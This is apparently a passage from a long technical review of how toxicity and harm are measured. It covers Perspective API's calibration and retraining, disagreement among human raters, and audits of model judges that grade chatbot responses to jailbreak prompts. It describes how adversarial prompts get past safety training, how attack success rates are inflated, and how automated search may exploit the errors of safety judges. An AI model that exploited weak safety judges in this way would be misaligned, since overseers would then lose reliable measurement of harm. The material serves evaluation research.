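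| Score | Half the texts are toxic | 8% are toxic, as in Civil Comments | 1% are toxic | 0.1% are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 8% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 17% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 26% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 44% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% | 50% | 9% |

A text is more likely toxic than harmless only if its score exceeds 1 − π, where π is the prevalence of toxic texts. At a prevalence of 1%, the score must exceed 0.99. Correcting the scores for prevalence never changes the order of the texts, so AUROC stays the same, and a researcher who looked only at AUROC would not notice that the scores needed correcting.

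Using the formula requires knowing the prevalence, which usually requires human labels. The assumption about unchanged texts is also often wrong. Perspective ranked the election tweets fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.899, but when Vidgen and colleagues fitted a correction to human labels, a score of 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only about 0.2. The prior-shift formula gives 0.2 if about 10% of tweets are toxic. The real share was probably lower, because even in a sample spread evenly across the score range, no rater marked more than 103 of 1,000 tweets as toxic. At a prevalence of 3%, the formula would give 0.07, which is below the fitted 0.2. Either these tweets differed from Jigsaw's reference texts in other ways, or the raters applied a different standard.

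### When no threshold works

Rescaling cannot fix a scorer that ranks texts by the wrong quality. In *Incivility or invalidity?* (2025), Gervais, Dye and Chin compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human coding of political incivility. They measured agreement by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

Hartmann and colleagues report that the best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. A scorer gets that result, for example, if its precision and sensitivity are both 33%, or if it catches every uncivil tweet but only one flag in five is right. Because the figure is the best across all thresholds, no correction that keeps the texts in the same order, including the prior-shift correction, could have improved it.

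The result is weaker evidence against Perspective than it seems, because F1, like precision, falls as the target becomes rarer. The example scorer described earlier, with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate, has an F1 of 0.46 at a prevalence of 1% and 0.08 at 0.1%. In the congressional data, at most about 20% of the tweets could have been uncivil, because with a higher share, flagging every tweet would have produced an F1 above 0.33. Still, Perspective would have produced a poor list for a user looking for uncivil tweets.

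Political incivility differs from toxicity, which is part of the problem. Hartmann and colleagues criticise several papers for using the toxicity score to measure incivility or hate speech without acknowledging the difference, including *Incivility is rising among American politicians on Twitter* (2023). That paper's conclusion could still be correct, because a poor measure can reveal a trend if its errors stay the same over time. To check this, human coders would need to rate tweets from each period.

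### Retraining without notice

Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain Perspective, because slurs and coded language change and the early models had known biases. But it did not let users choose a version. The response format in Google's specification has no field for the model version, and Jigsaw said in its announcement group that it could not notify users of every update.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how Perspective API's scores had changed by rescoring old texts. They first rescored RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues had scored by September 2020. In February 2023, about 10,000 prompts that had counted as toxic no longer did, and 232 had become toxic under the new scores. The paper reports a net drop of 49% in toxic prompts, although its counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after,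 give 46%.

The top of the scale changed most. After rescoring, the number of full sentences in the highest quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228, while the number in the lowest quarter rose to 48,600. Perspective's scores for threats and severe toxicity, which someone looking for the worst outputs would rely on, shifted more than its scores for general toxicity.

Many of the changes look like improvements. The score for a prompt that begins "Arthropods are invertebrate animals" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for one about an Indonesian football club called Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Scores rose for some prompts with swear words inside longer words, in one case from 0.10 to 0.78. But Pozzobon and colleagues picked these examples because their scores had moved furthest, and without new human ratings for the whole set, nobody can tell how much more accurate the scorer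 had become. Even if the scorer clearly improved, old and new results can't be compared. A developer who compared a 2023 model with published scores from 2020 could see a large drop in measured toxicity even if the model was no safer.

This happened on HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public benchmark that adds new models over time and keeps the scores of earlier ones. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models in April 2023, the share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place, with first being the least toxic. Its toxic share had fallen only from 10.7% to 9.0%, so the jump reflects how close together the models were as much as it reflects the retraining. The least toxic models mostly kept their places. But the benchmark was only about six months old, and anyone who used its ranks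 to judge which model was safer would already have been misled.

Some researchers mixed versions of Perspective API within a single study, using the published 2020 scores to divide the prompts into toxic and non-toxic groups and the current version to score the continuations. This made models look less toxic than they did when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well. The likely reason is that rescoring moves the mildest toxic prompts into the non-toxic group, which raises both groups' averages because those prompts fall between the two.

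Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing model outputs with the date they were scored, and rescoring every old output before comparing it with new ones. Benchmarks such as HELM could also keep a fixed set of control texts and score it again whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, the older models' outputs need rescoring.

### One scorer for filtering, labelling and grading

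Anyone who rescores the same texts can see that a score has changed, but errors are harder to notice when researchers use the same scorer at several stages of their work. Hartmann and colleagues describe three such uses of Perspective: developers filtered training data with it, researchers turned its scores into labels for new datasets and classifiers, and both groups graded the resulting models with it.

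Suppose Perspective mislabels 10% of the texts in a dataset and a researcher treats its labels as the truth. A new classifier that copies every label, including the mistakes, will have a measured accuracy of 100%, while one that agrees perfectly with people will have 90%. Researchers who choose the classifier with the higher result will keep Perspective's errors and discard the model that would have corrected them.

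Similarly, a filter that wrongly removes training text in a minority dialect leaves the language model worse at that dialect, as happened with African-American English. When the same scorer grades the model, the filtering appears to have worked, because the model produces fewer outputs that trigger false alarms and the test does not measure how well it handles the dialect.

In DeepMind's study, Welbl and colleagues kept Perspective out of their output filter but used it to filter the training data, because it most closely matched the target of the automatic evaluation. That choice was sensible for getting a low benchmark score, but it made the score weaker evidence of reduced harm. Their human study avoided this problem because the raters' judgements did not depend on Perspective's scores.

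### The closure and the replacements

Perspective API will go offline after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw is not offering users help with migration. In its closure notice, Jigsaw says that AI capabilities have evolved and that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. From January 2027, nobody will be able to rescore old outputs, as Pozzobon and colleagues advise, or score new models to compare them with published results.

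To preserve some of the record, Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 public datasets between May and August 2026. The archive covers 5,897,618 texts, about 96% of those they submitted, with most failures in languages that Perspective doesn't support. It includes Civil Comments and RealToxicityPrompts, and gives six scores for each text with the time of the query, the nearest available substitute for a version number. It contains identifiers instead of texts, so users have to obtain the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available. Because the archive covers only the service's final months, it doesn't show what scores earlier versions would have given.

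None of the replacements that Hartmann and colleagues discuss solves all of these problems:

- **Detoxify** is open, so users can keep one version and rerun it. But it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity from its training data, and it covers fewer than half of Perspective's 18 languages.
- **OpenAI's moderation service** is free and has 13 fixed categories. Users can call it through a name that always points to the latest model, so OpenAI can change the model behind it, just as Jigsaw did.
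- **Open guard models**, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, take their definition of harm from the operator's instructions. Two studies can therefore use the same model and measure different things, and readers can only tell if both publish their exact instructions.

Hartmann and colleagues base their argument on documentation and earlier research, and they did not test the replacements themselves. They acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be no better. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers reported alongside them.

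Anyone who switches scorers will also need a new threshold, since 0.7 on Detoxify may not flag the same share of texts as 0.7 on Perspective. A researcher can find a rough equivalent by running the new scorer on a dataset from the archive and choosing the threshold that flags as many texts as Perspective did. The two scorers may still flag different texts, though, and matching their totals doesn't show which one agrees better with human raters.

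## What 17,280 people counted as toxic

Checking a scorer against human raters is simple only when the raters agree. If two of five people call an output toxic and three don't, the researcher has to decide whose opinion the scorer should match. A large 2021 survey shows how often raters disagree and which people are more likely to call something toxic.

### The survey

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues recruited 17,280 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. A session paid one dollar, took a median of 13 minutes and covered 20 comments. Participants rated how toxic they personally found each comment on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". They also said whether they would want to see it and whether it should be allowed online. Five people rated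 each of 107,620 comments. This averages about 31 ratings per participant, so some people probably took the survey more than once.

The comments came from Twitter (67%), the anonymous message board 4chan (18%) and Reddit (15%). The team sampled them by Perspective score, taking more from the score ranges where raters in a pilot had disagreed. Half the comments scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and only 5% scored above 0.9. The survey therefore overstates how often people disagree about ordinary comments, and it contains few extreme ones.

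Raters disagreed at least slightly on 85% of the comments, but that includes trivial cases, such as one rating of "slightly toxic" and four of "not at all". Serious disagreement was rarer. On a scale from 0 to 4, the variance of five ratings can reach 4.8, when two people say "extremely toxic" and three say "not at all". The variance was 3.0 or more for 7.5% of the comments.

### Who flagged more

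Kumar and colleagues then estimated how each trait changed the odds that someone would rate a random comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits constant. The last column of the table uses these estimates to show what share of comments a person with each trait would flag if the comparison person flagged 30%.

| Trait | Compared with | Odds multiplied by | Share flagged, against 30% |
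|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Not important | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been the target of similar comments | Has not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.24 | 35% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Has seen similar comments | Has not | 0.78 | 25% |

People who had been harassed flagged more comments as toxic, and people who had only seen it happen to others flagged fewer. Kumar and colleagues suggest that targets empathise with other victims and that witnesses become desensitised. But participants answered the questions about harassment after the rating task, and those questions referred to the comments they had just read. Someone who found those comments unremarkable might be more likely to remember seeing similar ones, so witnesses would flag fewer comments even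 if they had not become desensitised.

Religion is the strongest predictor in the table, although the paper's summary emphasises groups at risk of harassment. Very religious participants were also much more likely to label a toxic comment as profane. A scorer tuned to the people who object most would therefore respond to swearing as well as to attacks on minorities.

### What the 86% gain measures

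The paper reports that tuning Perspective to individuals improved its accuracy by 86% on average. This involved no retraining. Kumar and colleagues kept Perspective's scores and chose a separate threshold for each participant. The target was whether that person wanted to see a comment, which is a different question from whether they found it toxic. (The paper's definition of the labels seems to have the two answers the wrong way round.)

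The 86% is a relative gain. Accuracy rose 31 percentage points, from 0.37 with one threshold for everybody to 0.68 with personal thresholds. The relative gain calculated from these rounded figures is 84%.

An accuracy of 0.37 is a very low baseline for a yes-or-no question. The team had picked the shared threshold to maximise F1, which ignores harmless comments that the scorer correctly passes. The result was a threshold somewhere between 0.18 and 0.49, low enough to flag between two-thirds and nine-tenths of this sample, with a precision of 0.35. The share of comments that people did not want to see follows from

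accuracy = 1 − unwanted share − flagged share × (1 − 2 × precision)

and comes to between 36% and 43%. A scorer that never flagged anything would therefore have matched people 57% to 64% of the time. Compared with that, personal thresholds gained somewhere between 4 and 11 points.

Even this smaller gain may be overstated. The paper describes no held-out test, so the team apparently fitted each threshold and measured its accuracy on the same few dozen comments. Participants who wanted to hide nothing got a threshold of 1.0, which almost guarantees a perfect match. For another 21.6% of participants, the best threshold was zero, which hides everything.

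Thresholds for whole groups helped much less, evidently because people within a group also differ a lot. Separate thresholds by age raised accuracy to 0.44, but those by LGBTQ+ status left it at 0.37, even though LGBTQ+ participants flagged considerably more.

A personal threshold also can't change the order of the scores. Perspective gave 0.83 to "holy shit, you are perfect!", which no rater found toxic, and 0.48 to a comment calling Republicans clowns, which raters rated 0.75 on average. Anyone who wants to see the first comment and hide the second needs a different scorer, because any threshold that hides the second also hides the first.

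### Three rules, three different tails

Most studies avoid the problem by combining the ratings into one number, but the rule they use to combine them determines which outputs rank among the worst. Suppose five people rate four outputs from 0 to 1, and a rating of 0.5 or more counts as an objection.

| Output | Ratings | Mean | Objections | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.40 | 2 | 1.0 |
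| B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.36 | 3 | 0.6 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 1.0 |

A and B have the same mean, but every rater finds B mildly unpleasant, while two raters give A the worst possible rating. An operator who rejects outputs with a mean of 0.4 or higher rejects A and B. Under majority vote, the operator rejects only C. If one objection is enough, the operator rejects A, C and D. No output is rejected under all three rules, and the choice of rule also affects VaR and CVaR, which are calculated from the combined ratings.

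Labeling an output toxic if any rater objects is the most cautious rule, but its results depend heavily on the number of raters. If each person has a 5% chance of objecting to a harmless output, independently of the others, the rule flags 23% of harmless outputs with five raters and 40% with ten. Kumar and colleagues rejected using the highest of the five ratings because a single outlier often determined the result. They used the median instead, which ignores two people out of five however strongly they object.

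### How far disagreement limits a scorer

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calculated how well a perfect scorer could do if it had to satisfy individual people instead of the majority. This first required separating real differences of opinion from slips, which was possible because the Jigsaw data contains about 100,000 repeat ratings, in which a person rated a comment they had already rated.

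Let p be the chance that a person gives an answer other than their usual one. Two answers from the same person differ if exactly one of them is a slip, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Among comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so p is 17.6%. The share of people whose usual answer is "toxic" is then

corrected share = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

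If 60% of raters called a comment toxic, removing the slips raises that share to about 65%, so about a third of the raters still disagree with the majority.

Gordon and colleagues then considered a scorer that always gives the majority's verdict. Measured against people's usual answers, it has a precision of 0.774, a sensitivity of 0.494 and an AUROC of 0.734. The sensitivity is low because more than half of all individual judgements of "toxic" concerned comments that the majority accepted. A real classifier trained on the same data scored an AUROC of 0.973 against majority labels but 0.726 against individuals, already close to the 0.734 limit. For a standard image recognition dataset, where people rarely disagree, the same procedure gives the majority-verdict scorer an accuracy of 91%.

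The 0.734 limit applies only to yes-or-no verdicts. With two possible scores, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and these figures imply a specificity of about 97%. A scorer that predicted the share of people who would object could rank the comments better, though any single decision based on its score would still displease the same people. The correction for slips is also rough. On 577 comments that some people had rated at least three times, it closed about a third of the gap in AUROC between people's single answers and their usual ones.

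In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) also found large differences in judgments of chatbots. They had 123 Americans of varied age and ethnicity rate each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Removing 19 careless raters left 104 ratings per conversation. The researchers compared the majority verdict with a trust and safety expert's label, which five other experts had checked.

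The expert and the crowd differed on 34% of the conversations: 30% were called unsafe only by the expert, and 4% only by the crowd. A scorer that perfectly reproduced the crowd's majority would be only 66% accurate by the expert's standard, and most of its errors would be missed harm. The experts write the guidelines for raters, so they may have been applying company policy while the crowd gave personal views. The conversations were adversarial, so the 34% doesn't apply to ordinary use.

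### Noise to average away, or information to keep

There is good evidence that some disagreement is noise. In the Jigsaw data, raters departed from their own usual answer about 12% of the time. Aroyo and colleagues removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. In *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024) also list sloppy work, ambiguous text and missing information as causes of disagreement. They cite a recommendation of at least 12 to 15 raters per text.

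Adding raters reduces random error. If 40% of all possible raters would object to an output, the share who object in a panel of five will typically be off by 22 percentage points, and in a panel of 15 by 13. But as the panel grows, the share approaches 40%, so the raters still disagree. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) cites earlier work in which the ratio of disagreement usually stayed constant even with many labels per item, and concludes that extra labels don't necessarily make the majority vote more reliable.

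The argument for keeping the disagreement is that it often depends on who the raters are. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues formed separate pools of African American raters, LGBTQ raters and raters who belonged to neither group. According to Aroyo and colleagues, the African American and LGBTQ pools' toxicity ratings differed significantly from those of the third pool. Averaging can hide such a difference. If a coded insult targets a group that makes up 10% of the raters, and only they recognise it, the output's mean rating on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.1 even when they all rate it 1 and everyone else rates it 0.

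Gordon and colleagues later developed jury learning, in which the operator chooses the mix of people whose opinions the model should predict. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports that moderators chose juries that were more diverse than the full set of raters, and that this changed 14% of decisions about toxicity. There is no neutral standard for checking whether the new decisions were better.

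If disagreement is noise, one threshold on the mean is enough, and outputs close to it need more ratings. If it is information, the threshold also determines how many objectors are enough. Suppose a missed harmful output costs M, a wrongly removed one costs F, and a share s of people would object. Leaving the output up has an expected cost of M × s, and removing it costs F × (1 − s), so the operator should remove it if

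s > F / (M + F)

Majority vote treats leaving up toxic content and removing acceptable content as equally bad. If leaving up toxic content is five times as bad, the operator should remove anything that more than one-sixth of people (about 17%) would object to. This requires a score that predicts the share of people who would object, and it still doesn't account for how strongly they object.

Personal thresholds avoid the choice, but they suit only cases where the content affects the user who sets them, as in a social media feed. They make little sense for instructions on making a poison, which could be used to harm someone else.

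If an operator needs a single threshold, the evidence favours keeping the individual ratings and being open about the rule it chooses. Keeping the ratings lets the operator average them later without losing the record of how raters disagreed.

### Sending contested outputs to people

A third option is to let the scorer decide the clear cases and send the contested ones to human moderators. That requires predicting disagreement for texts that nobody has rated. Villate-Castillo and colleagues trained one model to predict both toxicity and disagreement, which they define as

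disagreement = 1 − 2 × |share who say toxic − 0.5|

Disagreement is 0 for a unanimous panel, 0.8 for a two-to-three split and 1 for an even split. Moderators set the level above which a comment goes to review. The model's predictions of disagreement were off by about 0.17 on average, which is accurate enough to tell a unanimous panel from an even split but not to make finer distinctions.

A scorer's own uncertainty can be a poor guide to where people disagree. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 Civil Comments and used its confidence to find the quarter of comments that people disagreed on most. The AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance, because the model's confidence was often very high on sarcastic or coded comments. Yadav also asked the model six narrower questions about each comment, such as whether it was a threat or an insult,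 and measured how uncertain the answers were. That raised the AUROC to 0.75, but it was only 0.52 on a second dataset, about hate speech. The ordinary scores from Perspective and Detoxify were already better at finding contested comments, so those scorers did not need the extra questions.

Yadav found, however, that some less contested comments were more worth reviewing than the most contested ones. His main example assigns a loss of 5 to a miss, 1 to a false alarm and 0.5 to a review. If half of all people would object to a comment, removing it without review has an expected loss of 0.5, so a review saves nothing. If one in six would object, leaving the comment up and removing it both have an expected loss of 0.83, so a review saves 0.33. An operator who only wants to reduce expected loss should therefore review comments near the threshold of one-sixth. An operator who thinks that people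 should decide contested cases should review those near one-half and accept a higher expected loss.

In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) instead simulated a panel by prompting one language model to act as five moderators with different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. They compared the moderators' verdicts and reasons. On 1,000 items from the hate speech collection that Yadav used for his second test, the resulting signal had a correlation of 0.41 with human disagreement and an AUROC of 0.72 for finding the most contested quarter. Measuring only how evenly the five verdicts split gave 0.34 and 0.66. Asking one simulated moderator ten times and checking how often its verdicts matched gave 0.31 and 0.64, so comparing reasons improved the results more than using a panel did. Wawer and Chudziak treat the signal as a reason to ask people,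 and don't claim that five prompts reproduce human differences in values.

These methods may work worst on the items where they are most needed, those that split raters into opposing camps. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) finds that the variance of human ratings is moderately predictable from the text alone, but that models often underestimate the disagreement over such items. Output A in the earlier example is one of these, since three people found it harmless and two found it as bad as possible.

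## Model judges of harmful responses checked against human labels

Developers and safety researchers rely mostly on model judges to decide whether a chatbot's response is harmful, but studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other about how well this works. A large audit found that judges did little better than guessing, while other studies found that judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Much of the contradiction arises because the researchers chose different responses for people to label.

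### An audit with 6,642 human labels

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers at the Technical University of Munich and the Montreal institute Mila tested judges on responses to adversarial prompts, which are written to get past a model's safety training. They gave four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters 100 of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard collection, both directly and using several adversarial methods.

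People rated each response from 1 to 5 for how fully the model complied. A 1 meant outright refusal, a 2 meant engaging with the request but avoiding an answer, a 3 meant partial help with caveats, and a 5 meant full compliance. Responses rated 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves. Hired outside labellers, who first had to pass a ten-item quiz, labelled the other 4,272. The researchers checked 90 of the outside labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful, so careless labelling is unlikely to explain the results.

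People called 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) To test the judges, the researchers drew a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The four judges were guard models and similar classifiers, all from 2024. Three of them were 51%, 54% and 59% accurate overall. The paper gives the average over all four as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

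Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the response. HarmBench's own judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to the plain requests and 58% of the larger Gemma model's.

A badly placed threshold could produce figures like these, so the researchers also calculated AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. For the judge JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B's responses, AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the adversarial method. Neither moving the threshold nor recalibrating the scores in a way that preserves their order can fix a judge that ranks harmful responses barely higher than harmless ones.

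### What the audit's sample left out

Another automated judge, StrongREJECT, first scored every response from 0 to 1, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5. Most responses were refusals, and one adversarial method made as many as 10,000 attempts per request, so labelling everything would have spent the budget on responses that nobody disagrees about. Because of this filter, accuracy against human labels could be measured only on responses that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.5.

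Suppose a judge grades 10,000 responses, of which 8,000 are plain refusals that it always labels harmless and gives its lowest harm scores. Human raters label 440 of the other 2,000 harmful. On those 2,000, the judge is right about 55% of the harmful responses and 55% of the harmless ones, and its AUROC is 0.55. On all 10,000, its accuracy is 91% and its AUROC is 0.93. The judge will therefore look excellent to a researcher who tests it on a random sample, but barely better than chance to one who removes the refusals first. Kappa is more informative than accuracy here because it is only 0.31 on the full set.

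The audit's filter was also harsher than one that only removes refusals. DeepMind's output filter had let through the harmful texts that it missed, while the audit kept texts with high StrongREJECT scores, so the harmless texts that remained were StrongREJECT's false alarms. A judge that gave the same verdict as StrongREJECT on every response would flag everything in the balanced subset and have an accuracy of exactly 50%, however well it did elsewhere. Judges with similar weaknesses will tend to flag the same harmless texts, which moves their accuracy towards 50% too.

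The filter also excludes every harmful response that StrongREJECT missed, so the audit can't estimate StrongREJECT's sensitivity. For the other four judges, it can show only how many harmful responses they missed among those that StrongREJECT caught.

These objections don't overturn the finding that people disagreed with StrongREJECT on 78% of the responses it flagged, and that other judges could do little to separate its correct flags from its false alarms. This matters because published success rates for adversarial methods are based on counts of flagged responses. The human raters judged compliance and ignored whether the instructions would work. A standard that required usable instructions would probably have put even fewer responses in the harmful group. The 22% agreement rate isn't StrongREJECT's precision in any particular evaluation, though, because the researchers made sure to include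 at least 105 responses for every combination of model and method.

### Success rates corrected for precision

Researchers usually measure an adversarial method by its success rate, the share of harmful requests for which it gets at least one harmful response. If a judge decides what is harmful, every false alarm can count as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this with a simple formula:

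corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision

Suppose one method has a reported success rate of 80% and another has 40%, but the judge's precision is 20% on the first method's responses and 60% on the second's. The corrected rates are then 16% and 24%, so the second method is more effective. The audit found a reversal like this in one comparison, where the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest corrected rate.

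That method makes many attempts at each request, which gives the judge many chances to be wrong. If the judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless responses, 10,000 attempts at a request have a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm. RealToxicityPrompts has the same weakness, but with only 25 continuations per prompt.

The correction is rough. It leaves out harmful responses that the judge missed, and accounting for those requires the judge's sensitivity as well. It also treats each successful request as if it had a single flagged response. If a request has n flagged responses and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them is really harmful is

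1 − (1 − precision)ⁿ

If 22% of the responses a judge flags are actually harmful, and each flag is independently right or wrong, the chance that at least one flagged response is harmful is 22% for one response, 71% for five and 92% for ten. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. The assumption of independence is doubtful, however, because responses to the same request tend to resemble each other, so a judge that is wrong about one will often be wrong about the next.

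Having people read the flagged responses would be more reliable and fairly cheap. Rating five responses to each of 100 requests would take 500 ratings and cost about $105, at the 21 cents per rating mentioned earlier.

The audit also found that human-rated harm stayed roughly level while automated search refined the adversarial prompts. This could mean that the search was exploiting the judge's errors instead of producing worse responses. But the researchers acknowledge that the filter could have caused the same pattern, because it removed refusals that would have lowered the ratings from early in the search.

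### Studies in which judges match people

*Chain of Risk* had three people and two general-purpose judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3, score 80 texts from 1 to 5 on each of 20 safety principles. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbot behaviour that could encourage attachment or dependence, such as flattery or claiming to have feelings. It compared Claude Opus 4.6 with six people on 90 responses. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 3,000 responses in 12 South Asian languages. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5-mini label 7,838 machine-written texts that people had already labelled for hate speech, then checked it on 900 new texts.

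| Study | Texts with human labels | How researchers chose them | Judge and human | Human and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chain of Risk* | 80, on 20 principles each | Balanced across types of failure | Correlation 0.80 for reasoning, 0.82 for answers | 0.74 and 0.78 |
| Huang and colleagues | 90 | Responses paired with the rule they might break | Kappa 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | 3,000 | Balanced by harm, language and model | Kappa 0.64 | 0.67 |
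| Becker and colleagues | 7,838 | An existing collection, without refusals | 86.4% agreement | Not reported |
| Becker and colleagues | 900 | 100 at random from each of nine models | 87.6% agreement | Not reported |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | 6,642 | Only responses flagged by another judge | Average accuracy 57% or 53% | 95% in a check of 90 labels |

*Chain of Risk*'s judges agreed with individual people more closely (a correlation of 0.82) than people agreed with each other (0.78). If two people's ratings correlate at 0.78 and their errors are independent, each person correlates at √0.78, or 0.88, with the opinion they share. A perfect judge of that shared opinion would also correlate at 0.88 with each person. The judges' 0.82 is below that and implies a correlation of about 0.93 with the shared opinion. On this measure, the judges were slightly better than one person but not as good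 as the average of many.

The correlation overstates how well the judge and the person agree on severity, because the study pooled the scores for all 20 principles before calculating it. A response about poison has little to do with copyright or election interference, so both will give it a 1 on most principles. Suppose they always agree on which three of the 20 principles a text breaches, but each picks a severity of 3, 4 or 5 at random. The pooled correlation is 0.92, even though the judge can't tell which breaches are worse.

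The study's kappa for scores of 4 or 5 is better evidence about serious harm. For final answers, this kappa was 0.74 between judges and people, compared with 0.68 between people. The result is encouraging, but it also pools the principles and is based on only 80 texts.

Huang and colleagues got a less favourable result when they repeated their test on 180 new responses, 20 for each of nine rules. Kappa was 0.73 between people. For the model judges, it was 0.65 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.44 for GPT-5.4. The even split may have given difficult rules more weight than they had in the first test.

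### Agreement that comes from easy cases

A high agreement rate between judges can come mostly from refusals. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight judges sort 900 responses to adversarial prompts into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. One judge, Llama-3.1-8B, agreed with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of responses from a Gemma model. It never chose "compliance", although the reference judge did so 128 times. The reference judge called 71.6% of the responses refusals, so a judge that always answered "refusal" would have agreed with it almost as often.

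The same problem affects some of the best figures for new models. In Becker and colleagues' sample of 900, GPT-5-mini agreed with people on every response from GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS. But these models had refused or not answered about 83% of the prompts in the full dataset, and the judge found no hate speech in any of their other responses. Perfect agreement on 200 such responses is very weak evidence of how the judge would handle a hateful one. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* gives an extreme case without human labels. One judge gave translations of the same response the same safety verdict 98.67% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.09 because the judge gave nearly every response the same verdict.

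Refusals don't explain the 86.4% agreement on the older hate-speech collection, however, because its creators had removed them. About 46% of its texts were hateful, and GPT-5-mini flagged 92% of those. This is evidence that a judge can separate harmful from harmless text even without refusals, the easiest harmless texts to recognize. The important difference from the audit is probably that no other judge had selected the texts first. People had labelled both hateful and harmless texts, including harmless ones that any reasonable judge would pass.

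Nearly half the texts were hateful, which still inflates the judge's precision. The judge labeled 748 harmless texts hateful, about 18% of all the harmless ones, and missed 270 hateful ones. In this test, 82% of its hate labels were right. If only 1% of texts were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, that would fall to 5%. A judge with 86% agreement in a published test could therefore produce even more false alarms in ordinary use than StrongREJECT did in the audit.

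### Differences in harm, instructions and source model

Model judges agree more closely with human labels when the harm is explicit. In Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's study, kappa was 0.71 for prompts asking for harmful instructions, 0.59 for misinformation and conspiracy theories, and 0.56 for deliberately ambiguous prompts. Counting near misses as partial agreement raised kappa for misinformation to 0.71, which means that many of the disagreements in that category were about borderline labels.

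Kappa ranged from 0.69 for Hindi to 0.57 for Nepali. With about 250 labels per language, random error alone could produce roughly that spread among 12 languages. But agreement tended to be higher for languages with more digital text, which suggests that some of the difference is real.

Model judges can do poorly on subtle social judgements that people find easy. In the 180-response test, Huang and colleagues found that people agreed with each other on 90% of cases of flattery, while all three model judges agreed with people on only 65% to 70%. For fabricated personal details, such as a chatbot claiming to have a childhood, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people 97.5% of the time. Each of these figures comes from only 20 responses. GPT-5-mini's results for hate speech also varied by target, with an F1 of 0.96 for texts about Christians and 0.75 for texts about Asian people.

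*A Coin Flip for Safety* handles such differences with a benchmark of the 41 requests on which the judges had been most accurate, which raised average accuracy to 70%. Automated results are more trustworthy for those requests, but choosing them by accuracy exaggerates the improvement, because the judges were right on some of them by luck, and it leaves out the harms that judges handle worst. Huang and colleagues instead report agreement separately for each rule, which shows readers where to distrust the judge.

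Huang and colleagues revised their judge's instructions until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched their own reading of each rule. This helps explain why Claude agreed with people more often than GPT-5.4, which received the same instructions but had not been used to tune them. GPT-5.4 flagged 79% of responses for tactics that prolong a conversation, while Claude flagged 49%. The judges still ranked the tested models in almost the same order, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.96. A judge can therefore be good enough to compare chatbots even if its absolute rates are unreliable.

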